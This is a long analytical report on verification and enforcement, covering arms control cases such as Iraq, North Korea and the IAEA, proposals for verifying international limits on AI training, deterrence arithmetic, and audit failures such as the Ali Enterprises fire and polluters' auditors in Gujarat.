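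Coe and Vaynman think this is what happened in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow it. In 2002 American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence that the programmes continued. They knew how well Iraq had hidden such work before, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them, and the United States invaded the next year. The agencies' reasoning was close to that of Krass's metaphysical school, although Iraq's record gave them better grounds for suspicion.

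Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required, because it feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit the construction of their largest warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch from outside. According to Coe and Vaynman, the INF Treaty became possible once the American and Soviet governments saw inspections as less of a threat.

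These examples fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, so they don't show how often fear of exposure has been the deciding factor. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can also make agreements possible. States that used to rely on informal understandings may then sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, and states that used to expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

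### After detection

Finding a violation does little good if nobody is willing to respond. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, pointed out that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, returned to the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

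Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. An injured country can restore the balance by building the weapons the treaty had kept it from building. The violator may not mind. Iklé described its attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it gains if nobody notices the breach and is no worse off than before the treaty if somebody does.

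The condition for deterring companies with fines, *pd* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*), gives the same result. If the injured country only restores the balance, the violator's loss *L* is zero, and only certain detection makes cheating unprofitable. A punishment nine times the gain would lower the required chance of detection to 10%, as in the earlier example.

But punishment also burdens the country that imposes it. Iklé thought such a country had to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. He expected the world to forget a violation quickly, and the injured government to have other policies it did not want to endanger. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s believed that the United States lacked the military capability or the political will to respond to Soviet violations. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, similarly complains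 that Washington "typically is loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations by its opponents.

Forty years after Iklé's article, Roberts found that governments had set up commissions to handle compliance disputes and had learned more about when sanctions work. But treaties with many members had created a new problem, because a violation that threatens one region may not worry another. Middle Eastern states, for example, showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American allies had also become sceptical of American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons.

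Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the one for the INF Treaty, have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record. Even successful detection may not save a treaty. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

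### Limits on AI training

An agreement on AI would probably concentrate on training, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above an agreed amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Researchers largely agree that states today mostly could not verify such a treaty against a government determined to hide its runs.

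*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses. It still concludes that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after five years of serious effort, though their ability to verify rules on AI weapons would remain limited. States could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared AI project.

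*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification aimed at states determined to hide violations. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate devices that monitor network traffic or take measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. These other three need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

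Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They estimate that most of the methods they examined need years of research. States could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

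| What states would need to verify | What they could use soon | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Inspectors who count chips, and cameras that show whether any leave | Chips that report their location and resist tampering by a state |
| That known chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Secure monitoring devices, and a data centre that both sides trust to rerun samples of the work |
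| That there are no secret data centres | Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secure tracking of chips through the supply chain |
| That the model under test is the one in use | Basic protected computing environments | Environments secure against a state, and better tests of what models can do |

In its March 2026 update, *Summary*, MIRI is cautious about indirect evidence such as power use, because a state would try to make forbidden work look innocent. It adds that companies now sell chips designed to run models rather than train them, but a determined state might be able to train on these chips anyway. MIRI also thinks AI is still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it.

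These reports share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues, and Aaron Scher worked on both the Oxford report and MIRI's. Engineers have not yet built many of the proposed devices, let alone tested them against a hostile government, so the five-year estimate could easily be wrong.

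Harold Brown's double bind is also less secure for AI than it was for missiles. Suppose 20,000 chips can train a dangerous model in three months, and monitors reliably notice secret clusters of more than 5,000 chips. A violator with 5,000 chips would then need a year. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, the same chips could train the model in six months by the next year and in three months by the year after. The other side would have far less time to find the cluster and respond, even though the violator had hidden no extra chips.

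Daley warns that discovering a training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". By then, the injured country could not undo the violation by closing a data centre. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that increase in steps, such as tougher inspections or the loss of market access. A limit on training would still miss some advances, because developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions.

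### Ten weak checks

Harack and colleagues accept that every verification tool is imperfect and recommend combining several. Suppose ten checks each have a 10% chance of detecting a violation. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so together they have about a 65% chance of detecting it. If they share one weakness, so that a violator who defeats one defeats them all, the chance remains 10%.

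Most combinations of checks fall somewhere in between. If there is a 50% chance that the violator knows of a weakness that defeats all ten checks, and the checks are otherwise independent, the chance of detection is about 33%. Sensors and chips from the same untrustworthy supplier could fail together. The supplier's flaws would not stop a disgruntled engineer from reporting a violation, which is a good argument for combining technical checks with human ones.

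Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. If a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. The 87% figure is probably too high for a police state, where the same fear may keep all 200 silent.

### Violators who cannot risk being caught

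Cryptographers call a party that is willing to cheat but not to be caught a "covert adversary". A state that secretly breaks an agreement while hoping to remain a member is in this position. Even if it has excellent engineers and a large budget, inspectors need to catch it only once, so they can check a small random sample. The START treaty, for example, allowed short-notice inspections of randomly chosen missiles to confirm how many warheads they carried.

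Suppose that a forbidden training run consists of 300 separate jobs in a monitored data centre, and that inspectors examine 1% of all jobs. If examining a forbidden job always exposes it, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If concealment means that only 10% of such examinations expose the job, the chance falls to 26%. A 26% chance would still deter a state that stood to lose nine times what it could gain.

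However, the violator may blame the evidence on a malfunction. Suppose that inspectors examine 10,000 jobs a day and that their equipment wrongly flags one in every 10,000. They will get about 365 false alarms a year, and three genuine alarms would not stand out among them. If the parties accept only one genuine detection in five as proof of a violation, the 95% chance of catching the violator falls to 45%, and the 26% chance falls to 6%, which is below the 10% needed to deter the state.

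Treating every anomaly as a violation would be no better, because false accusations would soon destroy the agreement. Krass warned that ambiguities and suspicions would overload a system designed to catch everything. The parties can reduce the problem by testing the equipment together beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like. They can also agree in advance when an unexplained result entitles the other side to more data or a visit. It would then be harder for a state to keep blaming malfunctions while refusing visits.

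None of this deters a state that plans to leave the agreement openly as soon as it has the model it wants. Catching such a state helps only if others still have time to stop the training or prepare for the result.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better technology can hurt as well as help. It lets monitors learn more from less access, but records that show whether a training run was legal may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how fast a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. The other side can store these records and analyse them years later with better AI.

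A government that fears spying will share less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country can then demand stricter verification, which would require more access and make the first government more worried about spying. Daley thinks rapid progress in AI speeds up both parts of this cycle.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the minimum access that monitors need and the maximum that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement becomes harder to reach only if the maximum falls further than the minimum. Daley gives good reasons to think this could happen, but no evidence of which falls further.

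Daley's remedy is to design monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other information, and to let the inspected state audit what the other side collects and keeps. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but whether this would work for a whole treaty between rival states is uncertain. The remedy also would not persuade a country that expects a lasting lead in AI, because that country has little to gain from giving its rivals early warning.

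### How much checking states have accepted

Past treaties give some idea of how much inspection governments will tolerate. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, uses an Uppsala University database to score the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access carry the most weight. Other factors include whether inspections were automatic and how much of a weapon's life cycle they covered.

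| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 59 |
| New START | 57 |
| INF Treaty | 54 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 49 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions that Wan and colleagues attribute mostly to politics. The three highest-scoring agreements were treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had similar capabilities and similar reasons to demand strict inspections of each other. Agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification even when the weapons are just as dangerous.

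The scores measure how thoroughly a treaty provides for checking, not whether it worked. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal, and New START lapsed without a replacement, despite their high scores. A treaty with a low score may still succeed if nobody wants to break it. The rankings also depend on the weights, which Wan and colleagues chose during a two-day research event in April 2026.

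Governments are starting to discuss what an AI agreement might contain. Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It might include duties to disclose risks and some form of independent checking.

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so strict inspections would be hard to negotiate. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to be easier to apply to AI than deep access to systems and training data. Such an agreement could reassure governments that intend to comply and expose careless ones, but it would probably miss a secret training run.

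## Records, institutions and norms that later enforcement can use

A government that hides a training run under a weak AI agreement would still have to file false reports about it. Some defenders of weak checks see this as a benefit because someone may later be able to prove them false. They also argue that a weak inspectorate can gain stronger powers over time, and that regular checks turn compliance into a habit.

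### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring the required inspection agreement into force until April 1992, almost five years late. The next month it sent the IAEA a declaration of its nuclear material. Fischer (1997) recounts in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that North Korea also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and told them this was all it had ever separated from reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990.

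The inspectors could not search the whole country for undeclared plutonium, but they could test whether the declaration was consistent. Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and the plutonium and the waste both carry traces of the fuel's history. North Korea's samples of the two came from different operations. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). If both samples were genuine, there had to be more waste to match the plutonium and more plutonium to match the waste.

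A mismatch of this kind can be an honest mistake. Blix told the Council that such mistakes were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up, as it had with some of North Korea's smaller ones. The larger ones remained unresolved after months of discussion. Meanwhile, American satellite images had drawn attention to two sites that North Korea had not declared. Inspectors had visited one of them, a building, in September 1992. Their hosts had told them it had one storey, but images taken during its construction showed another below ground. At the other site, somebody had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it.

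North Korea refused a special inspection of the two sites, which it described as military, and on 1 April 1993 the agency's board found it in non-compliance. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the board found that North Korea had broken its duty to cooperate. That was much easier to prove than that it had built a bomb or hidden a particular amount of plutonium, neither of which the board found. The samples could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

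The declaration also made the satellite images easier to use. North Korea objected that the agency was relying on information from another country. The agency replied that its own samples and North Korea's own statements had already raised doubts, so it could not ignore the images. Without a declaration to contradict, it would have had little except a rival government's intelligence. (North Korea rejected the samples too. In 1995 the DPRK (1995) called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication" by the agency's staff.)

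The evidence had less effect than the agency hoped. According to Fischer, the Security Council only voted to "invite" North Korea to comply, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. In a 1994 deal, the United States promised to arrange fuel oil and two new reactors in return for a freeze on the nuclear programme. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two suspect sites. Fischer concludes that Washington could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, but could not accept further production.

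North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and has carried out several nuclear tests. Thirty years after North Korea's original declaration, the IAEA (2022) still could not confirm that the country's declarations were correct and complete.

### How long a record stays useful

A lie can also be easier to punish than the conduct it conceals. The American sprinter Marion Jones was never banned for failing a drug test, but she went to prison in 2008 for lying to federal investigators about her steroid use and a cheque fraud. California's SB 53 similarly penalises AI companies for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

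Stored declarations can deter violators even if nobody can check them at the time, because a lie may be exposed later. As an invented example, suppose that a false declaration has a 3% chance each year of being exposed by a leak or a defector. Its chance of being exposed within 20 years is about 46%. Distant penalties deter less than immediate ones, so suppose also that each year of delay makes a penalty matter 10% less to the violator. The 20 years of risk then deter as much as about a 20% chance of immediate punishment.

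If the violator gains 1 from a breach, keeps it and would lose 9 on exposure, an exposure chance of about 11% (1 ÷ 9) makes the breach unprofitable. A declaration that remains usable for 20 years easily exceeds that threshold. One that becomes useless after five years deters only as much as a chance of about 10.5% of immediate exposure, which is slightly too low. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their documents for five years, so a longer period might be an easy way to strengthen the law.

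Having filed false reports can make violators less willing to confess. A company that has filed four false reports has more to lose by confessing than one that never had to report. Reduced penalties for voluntary disclosure, like those in US export controls, make it easier for such a company to come forward.

Some records lose their value much sooner because the thing they describe can move. Iran had declared its stocks of enriched uranium to the IAEA, but stopped giving inspectors access to the affected sites after military attacks on them in June 2025. By March 2026, the IAEA (2026) had been unable to verify those stocks for more than eight months and could no longer give any assurance that the material at the affected sites had stayed in peaceful use. Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reported in September that inspectors had done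 no field verification in Iran for over six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors can still use the old figures to tell how much uranium there should be, but not where it is now.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The agency caught the mismatch in North Korea partly because of an embarrassing failure in Iraq. From the early 1970s, its inspectors had focused on accounting for the nuclear material that states declared. Iraq let them visit its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and they reported no diversion. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha itself.

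The inspectors had always had the right to request a special inspection if a state's information seemed inadequate, but they had never used it to look for undeclared material. After the discovery in Iraq, the board reaffirmed that right, and the agency began analyzing samples with more sensitive methods and became more willing to accept intelligence from governments. According to a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the 1993 presentation of satellite images of North Korea was the first of its kind to the board.

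North Korea's refusal exposed another weakness. Fischer calls the special inspection procedure "very confrontational", since asking for one amounts to an accusation. In May 1997 the board approved a standard text called the Model Additional Protocol, which makes wider access more routine. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that states that adopt the protocol give the agency more information and let inspectors visit undeclared locations. The agency considers that only these states give it enough access to give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material.

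The protocol is voluntary, and it spread slowly. In 2010, Chad became the 100th state to bring it into force (IAEA, 2010). By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with some kind of inspection agreement had the protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

One might expect the protocol to appeal mainly to states with nothing to inspect. Figures from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) suggest otherwise.

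| States without nuclear weapons, end of 2025 | Protocol in force | No protocol in force | Share with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| With nuclear facilities | 54 | 10 | 84% |
| Without nuclear facilities | 84 | 40 | 68% |
| Total | 138 | 50 | 73% |

The ten states with facilities but no protocol in force are Algeria, Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela. Iran applied the protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021. The protocol has therefore strengthened checks in most countries with facilities, but not in some of those that worry other governments most.

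Adopting the protocol also does not immediately lead the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both the protocol and a comprehensive inspection agreement in 2024. For another 61, it could reach a conclusion only about declared material.

The protocol may never become compulsory. Hiroshima for Peace quotes the objection that states without nuclear weapons should not have to accept more duties while the nuclear powers fail to disarm. Russia supports universal adoption but opposes making it mandatory. In November 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection terms of a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory", although they omit the protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with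 as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Iraq also had declared sites while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme.

### Did weak checks lead to stronger ones?

It took a war to expose the failure of the old inspections in Iraq, and years of routine visits had not persuaded governments to accept stricter ones. But when governments decided they wanted better inspections, they already had an agency with trained inspectors, laboratories and a board that could report a state to the Security Council. Little more than a year after the discoveries in Iraq, the agency was finding inconsistencies in North Korea. A new organisation would probably have taken much longer to get started.

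The IAEA has also kept expanding its tools. In 1993 it depended on the United States for images of North Korea. In 2025 it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Preparation seems to have helped with the ban on nuclear tests as well. In 1976, 13 years after negotiators left underground tests out of the first test-ban treaty, diplomats in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could share earthquake data. The group had no power to check anyone, but it ran trials of data sharing. In the first large one, in 1984, 37 countries exchanged measurements from 75 seismic stations. In the second, in 1991, countries exchanged full recordings of the ground's movement. A third began in 1995,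 while diplomats were negotiating a comprehensive ban. They finished the treaty the next year, and its monitoring system used many of the group's ideas.

Daley cites the group as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. The group had been working for well over a decade when the Cold War ended and the main nuclear powers became willing to stop testing. Its work did not create the political agreement, but it probably saved the negotiators from having to design and test a network from scratch.

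Daley wants American and Chinese specialists to begin similar trials of AI monitoring before their governments settle on negotiating positions. The specialists would test what each system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Daley warns that the seismologists took two decades and could rely on existing arms control institutions. AI specialists have neither that much time nor such institutions, so the trials would have to be short and easy to revise.

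It is harder to show that the Stockholm inspections of the 1980s had a similar effect. In September 1986, 35 states from Europe and North America agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and accept inspections of suspicious activity. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. That December, the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which required far more demanding inspections of missile sites.

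Although the Stockholm agreement came first, the same change in Soviet policy probably explains both agreements. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had offered on-site inspections of nuclear disarmament in January 1986, months before Stockholm. At most, the 1987 inspection gave nervous officials some practice and showed Soviet officers that they could host American inspectors without disaster.

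Cases like these are also easier to remember than weak arrangements that stayed weak. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had to send each other yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody checks the reports, and in the early 2020s only about half of the members submitted one in a typical year.

In the early 1990s, governments learned that the Soviet Union and Iraq had run secret biological weapons programmes, which was at least as alarming as Iraq's nuclear programme. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention expanded their reports and started to negotiate an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001. One important difference from the nuclear case is that the convention had no inspectorate to strengthen. Members would have had to create one, and any member could block it.

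CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes members' renewed negotiations over the reports, scientific advice and verification. By late August, delegates had agreed on about 93.5% of the text, at least informally, including the section on the reports. None of it counts unless they agree on the rest. Their last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. On verification, the text would mostly set up further discussions.

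Richard Guthrie's CBW Events report gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. If that is right, an agreement can be useful without ever becoming strong. But this case only weakly supports the argument that modest reporting duties will grow into real inspections. Participation in other reporting schemes has even fallen. More than 120 states reported their arms imports and exports to a United Nations register in its best years, around 2000, but fewer than half as many did by the late 2010s.

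These cases suggest that a weak arrangement is more likely to become stronger if it employs people who can build equipment, investigate discrepancies and ask for more powers. A duty to send reports that nobody reads gives later governments little to build on. Tax treaties are a partial exception. Requests for bank information achieved little after 2009, but automatic exchange followed within a decade. However, tax authorities already existed to use the information.

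### When control reduces goodwill

Regular checks might also make compliance feel normal. The Additional Protocol offers some evidence of this. It dates only from 1997 and states can still decline it, but according to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi acknowledged while defending the Saudi deal that many people consider it the standard. However, people inclined to cooperate may resent being checked, and some experiments have found that control makes them less generous.

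In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave one participant, the agent, 120 points and another, the principal, none. The agent could give points to the principal, who received two for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum gift or leave the agent free. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so principals should always have earned more by imposing a minimum. Most nevertheless did not impose one.

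| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift without control | Average gift with control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The lowest minimum, five points, reduced giving the most. It got little from selfish agents, and many generous agents gave less because they took it as a sign of distrust. The highest minimum also annoyed people, but it got enough from selfish agents to make up for this. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 on everybody than when a principal chose the same minimum. Routine inspections of every party should therefore offend people less than inspections that single somebody out.

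Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the two lower minimums with 476 students. Some participants again gave less when controlled, but in most of the repetitions the loss was too small to outweigh the benefit of control. The original result may have depended on who took part. It also concerned giving that nobody was obliged to do, whereas companies are obliged to follow safety rules.

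Adding a small penalty to a check may be riskier than having no penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose to about twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but lateness remained at the higher level. It did not rise in the four centres that never had a fine.

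One explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty because they thought they were paying for a service. Another, which Gneezy and Rustichini also discuss, is that parents had not known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and they inferred from the small fine that nothing very bad would happen. If so, the fine weakened deterrence by correcting an exaggerated fear. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from six centres how often fines backfire.

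Similarly, Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2010), in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, found that patients in Norwegian hospitals stayed longer where care providers faced fines for delaying their discharge. The much larger body of tax research is more reassuring. In the trials that Antinyan and Asatryan combined, warnings about enforcement raised compliance more than appeals to conscience did. The warnings may have offended some taxpayers into complying less, but they worried others enough to raise compliance overall.

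Tax differs from day care because people already expect enforcement, and the penalties usually exceed what the breach saves. Regulators who introduce checks in a field that has relied on goodwill, as AI safety largely has, are more likely to repeat the mistake of the Haifa day-care centres. They can reduce this risk by checking all companies on the same terms and setting fines too large for a company to treat as a fee.

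## How a clean result can mislead

Customers, investors and regulators use a clean result to decide how far to trust a company. How much trust the result justifies depends on which breaches the check could have found.

### What a pass is worth

In the invented example of 1,000 parties, 18% were in breach before the check existed. The check then deterred 30 opportunists and found 112 breaches. The other 888 parties passed, but 38 of them (4.3%) were still in breach.

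Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows where the improvement came from. The chance that a party is in breach, given that it passed, is

P(breach | pass) = P(pass | breach) × P(breach) ÷ P(pass)

Deterrence had already reduced the share of parties in breach from 18% to 15%, or 150 of 1,000. The check missed 38 of those 150, so a party in breach had a 25.3% chance of passing. In total, 888 parties passed, and the 38 in breach made up 4.3% of them. Deterrence therefore accounts for 3 points of the fall from 18% to 4.3%, and the clean result itself for almost 11.

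Determined violators always pass, so by the same formula they make up 1 × 0.01 ÷ 0.888, or 1.1%, of the parties that pass. This is slightly more than their original share of 1.0%, because the check removes other parties from the pool but none of the ten determined violators. A pass is therefore good evidence against an ordinary breach, but it doesn't make a concealed one any less likely.

A party that passes the check is three quarters less likely to be in breach, but its expected harm may hardly change if concealed breaches are much more harmful than ordinary ones. If an ordinary breach does one unit of harm and a concealed breach does 100, the average party did 1.17 units before the check (1,170 ÷ 1,000), and the average party that passed does 1.16 (1,028 ÷ 888).

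Repeating the check doesn't help much either. If the 888 parties were checked again, and the check again found 80% of the unconcealed breaches, the share in breach among those that passed would fall to about 1.8%. More repeats could not bring it below about 1.2%, because the ten determined violators would pass every time. A long record of clean results, like Lance Armstrong's, mostly shows that someone isn't breaking the rules carelessly.

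### When false assurance does harm

A clean result causes harm through false assurance only when someone relies on it, believes it covers more than it does, and drops a precaution that would have worked. A certificate that nobody reads does no such harm, and neither does one that leads a customer to cancel a useless inspection.

Suppose customers make their own surprise visits, which prevent half of the harm that determined violators would otherwise do. The 1,000 units of concealed harm in the example are the half that remains. If some customers stop visiting because they see clean results, harm rises by 10 units for every 1% of customers who stop. The check's entire benefit of 142 units is lost once about one customer in seven has stopped.

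If a concealed breach did only 17 times as much harm as an ordinary one, about 84% of customers would have to stop before the check did more harm than good. So false assurance is most dangerous where a few hidden breaches do most of the damage.

### The Ali Enterprises factory

On 11 September 2012, a fire destroyed the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, and killed more than 250 people. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, police investigators estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building. The building had no fire alarms, the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and the windows had grids on them. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

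Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory, Ali Enterprises, under SA8000, a voluntary standard for decent and safe working conditions. The US-based non-profit Social Accountability International (SAI) created the standard. A related body, SAAS, had accredited RINA to issue certificates, but RINA subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, a local firm that SAAS had not accredited. RI&CA audited the factory in June and July 2012.

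Accounts of those audits conflict. Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* (2018) reports allegations by a coalition of campaign groups that RI&CA never visited the factory and that its report falsely described several safe, open emergency routes. RINA (2018) replied that it had audited the premises in two stages, that the factory had met the standard, and that conditions had changed substantially in the two months before the fire. RINA has refused to release the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct.

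RINA's explanation is plausible for the exits, since someone can unlock a door for a visit and lock it again afterwards. It is less convincing for the mezzanine, unless the owners built it that summer. Workers may also have misled the auditors, since survivors said that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied about their working conditions.

Even an honest SA8000 audit covered less than a customer might assume. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) described it as an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. RINA (2014) said a certifier could not verify what a factory did from day to day, and that its assessment was "no substitute for the enforcement of local regulations on workplace safety".

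The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, relied on clean results. KiK (2014) said an independent firm had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety problems remained. KiK also mentioned the SA8000 certificate and said it had placed its orders "in doubtlessness and good faith".

It is harder to show that anyone dropped a precaution because of the certificate. KiK was already dealing with the factory, and three weeks left little time for the certificate to change anything. The four earlier audits are more likely to have given false assurance. Campaigners quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* argue that certification left the owners and KiK with no incentive to improve safety. They may be right, but nobody knows whether, without certification, KiK would have sent its own fire engineers or bought the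 same clothes with no checks at all.

The cause of the fire also remains uncertain. A court sentenced two men to death for arson in 2020, but Pakistan's Supreme Court gave them the benefit of the doubt and acquitted them in June 2026, according to Aaj News' *SC acquits two death-row convicts in Baldia Town factory fire case* (2026). Dawn's *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case* adds that a lower court set aside the life sentences of four factory employees in 2023. Working alarms and open exits would probably have saved many lives however the fire started.

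SAI's board banned subcontracting of SA8000 audits in Pakistan. ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supports the victims' families, reports in *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* that SAI also arranged unannounced fire-safety inspections of the other certified factories there. RINA says SAAS later revised the standard, particularly on fire safety.

KiK paid $1 million towards an emergency fund, which gave the heirs of each dead worker about $5,500. RINA and the victims' representatives went through mediation in 2019 under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, but RINA refused to sign the resulting settlement. The Italian National Contact Point (2020), the government body that handled the complaint, then recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture without admitting liability. The mediator's report remains unpublished because RINA did not agree to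 release it. ECCHR complains that certificates "generate a high level of trust while incurring almost no legal risk".

### Auditors paid to look away

If RINA's critics are right, the inspectors in Karachi missed hazards that were in plain sight. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why an auditor might do that. Since 1996 many of the state's most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who is supposed to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system at 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

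About half of the factories kept the old system. In a sample of these, auditors reported that only 7% exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. Staff from engineering colleges measured the same chimneys on unannounced visits and found 59% above the limit. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

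The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a factory's pass for particles. Of every 100 factories, 93 passed. Even if all seven that failed were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed. That is 56%, barely lower than the 59% for all factories.

At the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool. The colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

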